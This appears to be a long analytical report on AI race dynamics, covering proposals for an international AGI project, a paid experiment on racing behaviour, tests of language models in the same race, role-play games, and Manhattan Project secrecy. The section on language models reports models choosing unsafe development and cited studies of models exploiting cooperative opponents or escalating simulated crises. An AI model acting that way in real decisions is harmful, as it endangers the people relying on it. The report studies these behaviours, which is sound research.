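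This conclusion depends on how dangerous AI is. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, whereas it is 75 per cent for the three racing companies in Gan's main scenario. Someone who believed the higher figure might accept highly concentrated power in return for slower development. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that a large enough risk of AI takeover could outweigh their concern.

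They also reject the claim that a merger is inevitable. If selling advanced AI brings in more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects can both make a profit. A government can get the military systems it wants through contracts with separate companies. It could also keep any project from pulling too far ahead by requiring the leader to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. This would preserve competition but take away much of the lead that the monopolistic path requires.

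### A joint international project

Other states might accept a monopoly if they owned part of it. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium and a global cap on the computing power anyone could use to train a model. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such schemes with the Baruch Plan for atomic energy, which failed in 1946, and say that policymakers have shown less interest in them than in a national project.

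The philosopher William MacAskill gives a more detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He bases it on Intelsat, an international organisation that ran communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. Other countries, including China, could join later. The founders would leave out Taiwan to make China more likely to join.

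The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. With nine founders, the United States would need at least five others to agree.

To prevent rival projects, members would agree not to train models above a set amount of computing power without permission, and would accept checks that their other models could not automate much of AI research. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and nobody could use it unless two thirds of the founders agreed to unlock it. Outside countries that followed the training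 limit would get access to some models, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke it would lose all trade related to AI.

These rules would probably deter a small member from competing with the project, because it could not easily win alone and would lose its profits and its supply of advanced chips if it tried. The United States would be harder to deter, because it already has the leading companies and would host half the project's computers. Its partners could stop selling it chipmaking equipment, but the chips already in its data centres would keep working, so this threat would be weakest just before the project succeeded. The kill switches and the divided model are meant for that moment, but they would have to withstand tampering by the country that hosts the machines, and American engineers would still know how they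 built the system.

The training limit has a similar weakness. As methods improve, a secret national programme could achieve more with the same computing power. The organisation could lower the limit, but inspectors would then have to search for smaller sites that are harder to spot.

MacAskill thinks the United States might join to share the costs, recruit foreign talent and secure its supply of chips. Its allies could also threaten to withhold equipment or sell it to China. He admits many of these threats seem unlikely today, but thinks they would become more plausible if governments believed superintelligence was near. Bostrom, by contrast, thought countries should collaborate early, while nobody knew who would win. By the time the allies were frightened enough to make such threats, the United States might be too close to winning to give in.

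China would have much the same reason to fear this coalition as to fear the United States alone. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build artificial general intelligence could become a de facto world government. It therefore recommends temporary arrangements, with large benefits for outsiders and credible assurances about their sovereignty. Shared control would make those assurances somewhat more believable than an American promise, since changing the AI's basic rules would require several governments to agree. But this might not reassure China much, because the other founders are all friendly with the United States.

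A smaller step might be easier to agree on. MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, proposes that the United States pause frontier development for a month and call an international convention when a panel of experts finds that AI has crossed a set threshold. A clear leader would lose fairly little by pausing for a month. But the experts would have to define the threshold in advance, and a country about to cross it would have a strong reason to argue that it had not.

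## Experiments with human players and AI models

In the models so far, developers either work out their best reply or copy whoever is doing well. People in a real contest might do neither, so some researchers have observed how people behave in one. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who also worked on the evolutionary models, ran a small AI race with paid volunteers and published the results in July 2026 in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

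The data supported neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses, which they had publicly recorded before collecting any data. They had expected people to play more safely when the risk was higher, and a person's general appetite for risk to predict how that person raced. The paper's positive findings are more likely to be due to chance because they come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns after seeing the data.

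### The rules of the race

Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one rival. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average and nobody knew which round would be the last. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

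Players also earned a few points each round. If both chose safe, each got 1 point, and if both chose unsafe, each got 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.

As in the evolutionary models, unsafe moves raised the risk of a setback that wiped out a player's earnings. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback. Their risk was the share of rounds in which they had made unsafe moves, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment. A winner who had made unsafe moves in half the rounds therefore faced a risk of 5, 30 or 45 per cent.

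### What a calculating player would do

Suppose that each player has to be either always safe or always unsafe, and call the maximum risk p. Over nine rounds, two safe players can each expect 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 points. A player who is unsafe against a safe rival wins the whole prize and can expect

(1 − p)(100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1 − p).

Mutual safety is an equilibrium when a player who switches to unsafe play against a safe player would expect no more than 59, which requires p to be at least 0.515. Two unsafe players each expect (1 − p)(50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − p), while a safe player facing an unsafe one gets 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. Mutual unsafe play is therefore an equilibrium when p is at most about 0.921.

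| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The treatments with a maximum risk of 60 and 90 per cent are trust dilemmas, because they fall between the two thresholds, where safe and unsafe play are both stable. At 10 per cent, unsafe play is better whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. No treatment was a prisoner's dilemma, which would need a maximum risk between about 13 and 51 per cent.

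The two trust dilemmas require very different amounts of trust. When the risk is 60 per cent, a player should play safe only if the rival is more than 68 per cent likely to do the same. When the risk is 90 per cent, a 3 per cent chance is enough. Players who reasoned this way would have been much more careful in the riskier treatment.

In the actual game, players could change their minds between rounds, so a player facing a rival who is always safe could make one unsafe move and then play safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that single move carries a 10 per cent risk and wins the whole prize, so it is worth about 99 points instead of 59. Domingos and Han therefore add two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other starting unsafe. With these strategies included, always playing safe is never an equilibrium. When the maximum risk is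 10 or 60 per cent, only unsafe play is stable. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy the rival.

Starting safe does well at 90 per cent partly because the rules let a player who stays half a step behind an unsafe rival collect the payments for each round with no risk of a setback. An AI company would not have this protection if the winner lost control of a superintelligence.

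### What the players did

From the second round on, players made unsafe choices 64.0 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 55.8 per cent when it was 60 per cent and 56.4 per cent when it was 90 per cent. The preregistered comparison was between the last two, which are practically the same. An evolutionary model with the four strategies fits these results very badly. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study with language models, reports that the evolutionary model at its main setting predicts 98 per cent unsafe play at a maximum risk of 60 per cent and 2 per cent at 90 per cent. Domingos and Han get a better fit by making the simulated players 200 times less sensitive to payoffs and more inclined to try strategies at random.

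The researchers added the 10 per cent treatment after seeing the first results. The drop from 64 to 56 per cent is only just statistically significant. The two groups' sessions also took place months apart, and South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group but 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. In the regressions, which control for nationality, the treatment has no significant direct effect.

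Small stakes may explain why the players ignored such a large difference in risk. A winner who was unsafe 56 per cent of the time faced a 34 per cent risk of a setback in one treatment and a 50 per cent risk in the other. On winnings of about £2.30, the higher risk adds less than 40 pence to the expected loss. This is weak evidence that a company's directors would be equally indifferent to a similar rise in the chance of losing the company.

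The exploratory regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The coefficient for a rival's unsafe move is 0.607 on the log-odds scale, so such a move multiplies the odds that the player's next move will be unsafe by e^0.607, or about 1.8. This would raise a 50 per cent chance of an unsafe move to 65 per cent.

| What had happened | Coefficient | Odds of an unsafe move multiplied by | A 50% chance becomes |
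|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's last move was unsafe | 0.607 | 1.8 | 65% |
| Player was one step further behind | 0.296 | 1.3 | 57% |
| Player's own first move was unsafe | 0.217 | 1.2 | 55% |

The response to the rival is the most reliable of the three (p = 0.002) and appears in every version of the main regression. It is weaker in the preregistered analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline level of unsafe play. There the coefficient falls to 0.282, which multiplies the odds by only 1.3, and narrowly misses statistical significance. People who match their rival's choice to race or hold back are behaving as one would expect in a trust dilemma. This is mildly encouraging for the cooperative path, though the same habit can keep two players playing unsafely after one bad round.

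The evidence about falling behind is much weaker, even though it gave the paper its title. The coefficient for being behind is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the regression omits the first-round choice. It also applies only when both players have just played safe. When a player has just been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimates show the opposite pattern, and players who are ahead take slightly more risk. Pham and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict people's moves from the same data. The rival's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the predictive weight, and the gap between the players for 14 per cent. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea, found in several of the formal models, that the follower cuts corners because it is behind.

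The link with the first move is also only suggestive, because it is not statistically significant in the full regression. All of these links are associations. Domingos and Han point out that each move depends on everything both players have done before, so the regressions cannot isolate the effect of one unsafe move.

### Private harm and shared harm

A setback in this game hurts only the player who took the risk, whereas the disasters in the models of Gan, Tan, and Fudenberg and Koh hurt everyone. If a setback to either player wiped out the earnings of both, the thresholds of 0.515 and 0.921 would not change, because the danger from an unsafe rival would reduce the value of both of a player's options by the same fraction. Tan relies on the same cancellation.

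But a player would need less trust to play safe. At a maximum risk of 60 per cent, joining an unsafe rival would be worth 10.9 points instead of 27.2, and playing safe would be justified if the rival had at least a 46 per cent chance of doing the same, down from 68 per cent. People might not notice the difference, given how little attention they paid to the risk to themselves. They might also dislike endangering someone else, which an experiment with private harm cannot measure.

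Unlike companies, players could not talk, sign an agreement, merge or hide anything. They saw each other's moves, progress and risk after every round, which is far better monitoring than any AI company has of its rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, quick detection makes restraint easier to sustain, but these players had it and still chose the unsafe option more than half the time. However, their game rewarded unsafe play in every round and gave them no way to make promises.

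### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, tested language models in the same race. They compared 340 of the human players with seven models: two from OpenAI, three from Google and two from Anthropic. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself.

Over the first five rounds, people made unsafe moves 56 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were relatively cautious, at 22 and 33 per cent. Only GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent, came close to the human average.

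The models also reacted differently to the size of the risk. The next table gives the share of unsafe moves for people and for the five models with published figures for each treatment.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
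| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Races played by the same model also resembled each other much more than races between people did. Pham and colleagues used an algorithm to group the first five rounds into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 showed two and 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano was again the exception, since about half of its games fitted none of the patterns.

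An extreme policy can be a good one. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe on almost every move when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and on almost none when it was 90 per cent. Its overall unsafe rate of one third suggests that it was nearly always safe at 60 per cent as well. Two players who trusted each other should follow this policy in the simplified game with only two strategies. They would each earn about 61 points at 10 per cent and 59 at the two higher risks, whereas two players who were always unsafe would each earn 27 at 60 per cent and 7 at 90 per cent.

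If companies delegated such decisions to AI, the choice of model could therefore matter more than the size of the danger, and the wording of the instructions could matter even more. Pham and colleagues told models that they were playing executives with different attitudes to risk. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' measured appetite for risk was almost unrelated to how they played (a correlation of −0.015). A company that handed the decision to a model would still be making it through its instructions, which rivals could not see. Inspectors verifying a slowdown might have to read those instructions too.

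Each model played only against itself, so the experiment did not test a cautious model against a bold one. The payoffs suggest that the cautious model would lose. At a maximum risk of 60 per cent, a player who always plays safe can expect 5.4 points against a rival who always plays unsafe, while the rival can expect 48.6. A company whose cautious model kept losing in this way would be tempted to replace it.

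This danger has shown up in other games. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which tests models in simulated nuclear crises, describes an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in which OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative and did disastrously against hostile opponents, while Google's models exploited cooperative ones. It also cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models and found that their willingness to cooperate varied by developer and model generation. Results for one model may therefore be of little use in predicting how its successor will behave.

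Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three to five copies of the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83 and 87 per cent. Adding players also changed the payments for each round, so these results can't be used to test the models in which danger rises with the number of developers.

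It is unclear how well the models understood the game. To check comprehension, Pham and colleagues put 685 questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and fairly old model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly reconstructed the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time and calculated an expected payoff only 17 per cent of the time. When the letters P and Q replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe", its choices also depended on which letter stood for which word. A much stronger model would probably do better, but someone would have to test it before trusting it with such a decision.

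An advantage of using language models as experimental subjects is that researchers can read both their private reasoning and their messages to each other. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) used this to study when simulated agents attack, and found that letting them communicate reduced conflict by 22.5 percentage points. Players in the AI race experiment could not communicate, so they may have been less cooperative than real developers would be. The paper notes that experiments with language models cannot replace history, formal theory or experiments with people.

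### Role-played strategy games

People can negotiate in *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game typically has four teams, which represent governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours. Teams can also make secret moves, so players can try a quiet path as well as an agreement.

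*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who had run 43 of these games over four years. It reports that racing tended to destabilise the simulated world and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players repeatedly reached international agreements, but these were often fragile. Cybersecurity was very important, and unexpected crises could completely change a game's course.

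These outcomes are more lifelike than a count of safe and unsafe moves, and they bear on all three paths. The agreements that players sign and then struggle to keep resemble the cooperative path. The importance of cybersecurity fits the worry that a monopolist could lose its lead through theft. But it is hard to tell how much the outcomes depend on the players and how much on the game. Its designers decided how fast AI would advance, how dangerous it would be and what an attack could achieve, so an unchecked race may end badly because the rules make it.

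The evidence also comes largely from the recollections of facilitators, several of whom helped to create the game. The 43 games were not independent tests, since they shared much the same rules and the same small group of facilitators. Players knew that the game would end by the evening and that nobody would lose a job, an election or a war. They may have cheated more freely than real ministers would, or cooperated more readily because they had come to an event about the dangers of AI.

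The game's creators originally made fairly modest claims for it. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), which they wrote after 30 events, presents role-play as a way to illustrate plausible futures, find the important decisions and expose gaps in research. Role-play is well suited to testing the wording of a proposed agreement, because any loophole a team finds is real, however small the stakes were. But even if no team finds one in 43 games, the agreement may still fail when governments have years to look for a way round it.

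## The Manhattan Project as a test of secrecy

The people who built the atomic bomb did not know when or how their race would end, unlike players in a strategy game. Historians can now reconstruct much of what each side knew about the others. The Manhattan Project is an imperfect test of the quiet path, because its leaders hid the bomb to build it first, not to build it safely. But it shows how well a very large project can be kept secret, how its rivals behave in the meantime, and what happens to safety work done in secret.

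German chemists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938, and the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) divides the American programme into about half a year without serious government involvement, three years with a small commitment and three years with a huge one. The last period began in September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge. The government had spent about $15 million in the previous three years. By the end of August 1945 it had spent $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices, which was equal to only nine days of American war spending. Employment peaked at about 125,000 in June 1944, but turnover was so high that about 500,000 people worked on the project at some point.

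Most of the money went on factories. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where workers separated the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs, received 60 per cent. Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium, received 20 per cent. Los Alamos in New Mexico, where scientists designed the bombs, received only 4 per cent.

### The physicists' publication ban

The secrecy began with the physicist Leo Szilard, well before any government took an interest. In 1933 he had realised that if a neutron could split an atom and free two more neutrons, the reaction might spread and release enormous energy. When he heard about fission in January 1939, he tried to persuade other physicists to stop publishing on it. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!", as the historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*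 that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought they should assume it would happen and take precautions.

The next step was to find out whether splitting uranium releases neutrons, and how many. Only one other group, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris, was doing the same kind of experiment as the physicists at Columbia. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that they might need to withhold their results, and promised to cable if anyone agreed on a plan. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own work on fission but didn't mention secrecy. The French heard nothing more for weeks, so they published their finding that fission does release neutrons.

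The Columbia group had found the same thing by mid-March. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, wanted to hold the result back. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's decision. Szilard and his friends then won over Niels Bohr of Denmark, leading British physicists, a competing group in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review*. Under their plan, physicists would still send papers to journals, which would record the date but delay printing, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the results privately.

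Only the French refused. They believed in open science and expected nuclear power long before any bomb. They might also have needed to publish first to get research funding, and they doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees. They had also read a press release suggesting that the Washington group had already announced the discovery, though that group had found a different, harmless effect. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of 1945, Smyth instead blames an American letter sent to the *Physical Review* before everyone had joined the pact. In both accounts, the pact failed partly because people who had not yet joined appeared to breach it.

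On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, enough to make a chain reaction look likely. (The true figure is about 2.5.) Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

The French were in something like a trust dilemma, since withholding made sense only if everyone else withheld too. Szilard thought the Americans should withhold anyway, because they would then know the French results without the French knowing theirs, and Joliot-Curie would have to agree to withhold too. Nobody tried this, because George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, decided that secrecy was hopeless. Ord relates such cases to the "unilateralist's curse", in which any one party can release information, so the party that thinks release least harmful decides for everyone.

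A ban did succeed a year later. Scientists in Britain, France and Germany had stopped publishing on fission when war broke out, but Americans had not. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* described how two physicists at Berkeley had made neptunium, the first step towards plutonium, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded the journals to send papers on fission to a committee, which held back the sensitive ones, though their authors would eventually get credit from the original date. Within weeks the committee controlled everything Americans published on fission, without government help.

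Szilard's plan had also protected authors' credit, so that protection can't explain why his ban failed and Breit's succeeded. A more likely reason is that German troops were overrunning France in June 1940, and physicists who had disliked secrecy now felt they were almost at war. Breit also needed agreement within only one country.

### The graphite measurements

A nuclear reactor that runs on ordinary uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many. The main candidates were graphite, which is a form of carbon, and heavy water. In April 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and got a very low figure. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish it. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram took Szilard's side this time.

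In January 1941 the German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested the purest graphite that German industry made in quantity. They concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so the German programme turned to heavy water. The world's main heavy-water plant was in Norway, where the Allies repeatedly sabotaged it. Weart therefore thought that publishing the American figure for carbon's absorption might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

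*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) uses the wartime records to reach a different conclusion. The table gives absorption in millibarns, and lower is better. The corrected figures use modern data.

| Material | Wartime figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Pure carbon | 3.0 (Fermi), 7.5 (Bothe) | 3.2 |
| German graphite, 1941 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
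| Ordinary American graphite, 1942 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| American graphite made for reactors, 1942 | 5.0 | 4.1 |

Bothe was badly wrong about carbon, but he was right that German graphite was a poor moderator. The graphite contained about seven parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Fermi's figure for carbon was nearly correct, but almost certainly by accident. When the Americans repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9.

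Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected the boron within months of Bothe's experiment. A German army review in February 1942 took his finding into account but judged that making purer carbon was practically impossible. Germany had stopped receiving American petroleum coke, the best raw material for graphite, in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of every kind of coke. The Americans solved the problem only when they found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania and gave their graphite order the highest priority in the war economy.

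If Fermi had published, Bothe might have suspected his sample instead of carbon itself, and the Germans would have learned that Americans took graphite reactors seriously. But they would still have lacked pure coke. Ord thinks the secret probably did force the Germans to rely on heavy water, but he points out that Soviet physicists published accurate figures for graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940 and the Germans apparently did not notice. Withholding the measurement therefore probably made little difference to Germany, though Szilard could not have known that and was right to be careful.

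In May 1940 he also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper that explained how to make plutonium. The Germans worked out the idea for themselves two months later, and the British did so early in 1941. Soviet scientists learned it only in 1943, from spies.

### Compartments, censors and a hidden budget

The Army built a much larger system of secrecy on top of the scientists' ban. Groves divided the work into compartments, so that people learned only what their own jobs required. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein notes that the vast majority of workers did not know the project's purpose. Suppliers also had to work without explanations. Park and colleagues recount that a contact at the graphite manufacturer told one physicist that his orders from Washington were to "do what you tell me to do and shut up".

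The code name "Manhattan District" revealed nothing about the work, and the wartime Office of Censorship tried to keep the subject out of the newspapers. *Narratives of Manhattan Project secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes even recreational sports at Oak Ridge as part of the security system. At Los Alamos, the physicist Richard Feynman found the rules absurd and amused himself by cracking safes and teasing the guards about a hole in the fence.

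Officials also kept the project secret from Congress. Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research for President Roosevelt, told him it would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" to defend the budget before a committee. The early money came from the president's discretionary funds. When members of Congress, including Senator Harry Truman, asked what the project was for, officials turned them away. Officials eventually told a few politicians, who approved further funding and kept their colleagues quiet. The cost grew to five times Bush's estimate of $400 million, with almost no outside scrutiny.

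### Whom the secrecy kept out

Secrecy worked fairly well against Germany. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, describes how captured German physicists heard about Hiroshima on the BBC while the Allies secretly recorded them. Werner Heisenberg, the most famous of them, did not believe the news at first.

But Germany had very poor intelligence inside the United States, and Wellerstein thinks this explains most of its ignorance. There were plenty of clues in print. TIME reported that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret, and that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because there was so little new research to publish.

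Ord thinks that with good information about the American programme in 1942, the Germans would very likely have expanded their own instead of cutting it back. If so, concealment did keep a rival from speeding up, as the quiet path requires, though it helped that Germany made little effort to find out. There is much less evidence about Japan. Some accounts imply that Japanese scientists were suspicious, but Wellerstein has not seen much about what they knew. Japan had about 100 researchers and could hardly have caught up anyway.

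German secrecy had the opposite effect on the Americans. As in the missile scare of 1957, not knowing what their rival was doing made them more dangerous. After their first reactor worked in December 1942, some American scientists feared that Germany had been running one for years and might use its radioactive products to poison Allied food. By mid-1943 they were working out which substances would work best in a poison weapon of their own. They stopped when further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to attempt such an attack.

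Secrecy kept some information from the American public and most of Congress, though Wellerstein says that shortly before Hiroshima the new weapon was an "open secret" among Washington politicians and journalists. Secrecy failed most completely against the Soviet Union, a wartime ally that became the main rival after the war.

### What the Soviet Union learned

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist and Red Army lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to do the same. Wellerstein mentions that a group of Indian physicists made the same inference. Both cases support Bostrom's point that outsiders can trace a secret project through its scientists' papers. Ord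 is unsure whether the United States could realistically have avoided this.

The effect of Flyorov's letter is less clear. Maslov had already proposed military use of atomic energy in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941), drawing on recent published research. In autumn 1941, John Cairncross, a British official, had also passed the Soviets a summary of a secret British report that found a bomb feasible. Moscow did not act on it, partly because the German army was approaching the city and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942, after more intelligence had arrived.

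Much better information began to arrive in spring 1943, when a physicist whom the Soviets called Perseus supplied summaries of 237 American research papers. Soviet scientists learned that a reactor could run on ordinary uranium and make plutonium for a bomb. Three spies at Los Alamos then revealed the plutonium bomb's implosion design, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates.

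- Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, described the implosion bomb and the purification of plutonium in October 1944, by Ord's account.
- David Greenglass, a machinist, passed on details of the explosive lenses that focus the blast, and of the device at the centre that starts the reaction.
- Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British team, gave the fullest information. Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root* describes his September 1945 report on American production rates and improved designs. A month later Beria received a detailed plan of the bomb.

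Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, noted in 1944 that the latest batch of documents alone came to about 3,000 pages. Most of the spies acted from conviction, and some found offers of money insulting. Historians identified another Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019 (*Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, The Moscow Times, 2019). A project's leaders may therefore never learn how much of their lead they have lost.

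Even the project's official history, the Smyth Report, revealed useful information to the Soviet Union. Groves published it in August 1945 to define what scientists could safely discuss. The first version contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Officials removed the sentence from the second version. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

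### The surprise of August 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, sooner than American officials had expected. The table shows the intelligence estimates collected in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005). It also includes a 1948 remark, quoted in Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, by Arthur Compton, who had directed one of the project's main laboratories.

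| Date of forecast | Source | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | US intelligence | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | US intelligence | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| 1948 | Arthur Compton | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |
| July 1948 | US intelligence | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | US intelligence | Same as July 1948 |

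The last forecast of the Soviet test came five days before it happened, and the date given as most probable was almost four years too late. Analysts had relied on pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had little usable uranium. In early 1947 an informant at a chemical plant in East Germany reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year, and the only plausible use for so much was to make uranium metal. By one calculation, the shipments were enough to make 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts decided that Soviet ore reserves could not support such a programme and kept their estimate.

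This matters to any leader that plans to use its lead to work on safety. If the United States had planned on having until mid-1953 for careful work, its lead would have ended before that work was half finished.

### How much time the spies saved

Ord reports that historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet bomb programme one to two years. The two-year figure comes from Richard Rhodes, who reasons that without spies Soviet scientists would have learned about plutonium in August 1945 instead of March 1943. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Holloway thinks stolen secrets saved "months or even years". Wellerstein leans towards thinking they saved almost no time, because in his view getting a first bomb depends mostly on the resources a country devotes to it.

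The estimate of two years is probably too high. The Soviet project was small until Hiroshima, so two years of extra knowledge did not speed it up by two years. Stalin started a crash programme only after the bombing, which no secrecy could have hidden. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that even then the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the project, about half of them finding and mining ore.

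A bomb needs both a design and enough plutonium, so a stolen design brings the test forward only if the design would otherwise have been finished last. Suppose the plutonium takes four years, and the design takes five years without spies and three with them. Spying then speeds up the design by two years but the test by only one. Chernyshev (2025), who works at a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, also stresses the shortage of uranium. He calls intelligence paramount up to 1945 but gives Soviet scientists most of the credit after that. His institution has an obvious interest in this account, but Holloway also says that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without spies, though more slowly.

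If spying saved the Soviet Union about a year, the American monopoly would have lasted five years without it instead of four. Ord is more worried about how fast ideas leaked. He estimates that key discoveries reached the Soviet Union between two months and two years after Western scientists made them. He concludes that an AI project with security as good as Los Alamos's would have almost no lead to use for safety work at the end, so it should do that work as it goes along.

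### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The Manhattan Project did investigate one danger to the whole world. In the summer of 1942 Teller and J. Robert Oppenheimer, later the head of Los Alamos, led a group that studied whether an atomic explosion could set off a much larger hydrogen bomb. Teller realised that the explosion would be hotter than anything before it on Earth. He worried that the heat might fuse nuclei in the air or the sea, and that the reaction might spread around the planet.

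Some members of the group did not take him seriously, but Oppenheimer told his superior, Compton. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The physicists immediately did further calculations, which convinced Teller and the others that the reaction could not sustain itself and had seemed possible only because of Teller's very pessimistic assumptions.

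They were right, and they reached their answer three years before the first test, so there is no sign that a deadline cut the work short. The race may still have influenced them, because they feared a German bomb and badly wanted their own to work, which gave them a motive to accept a reassuring answer. Secrecy also meant that nobody outside the project could check the calculation. Ord remarks that an ordinary academic paper gets more outside review than it did.

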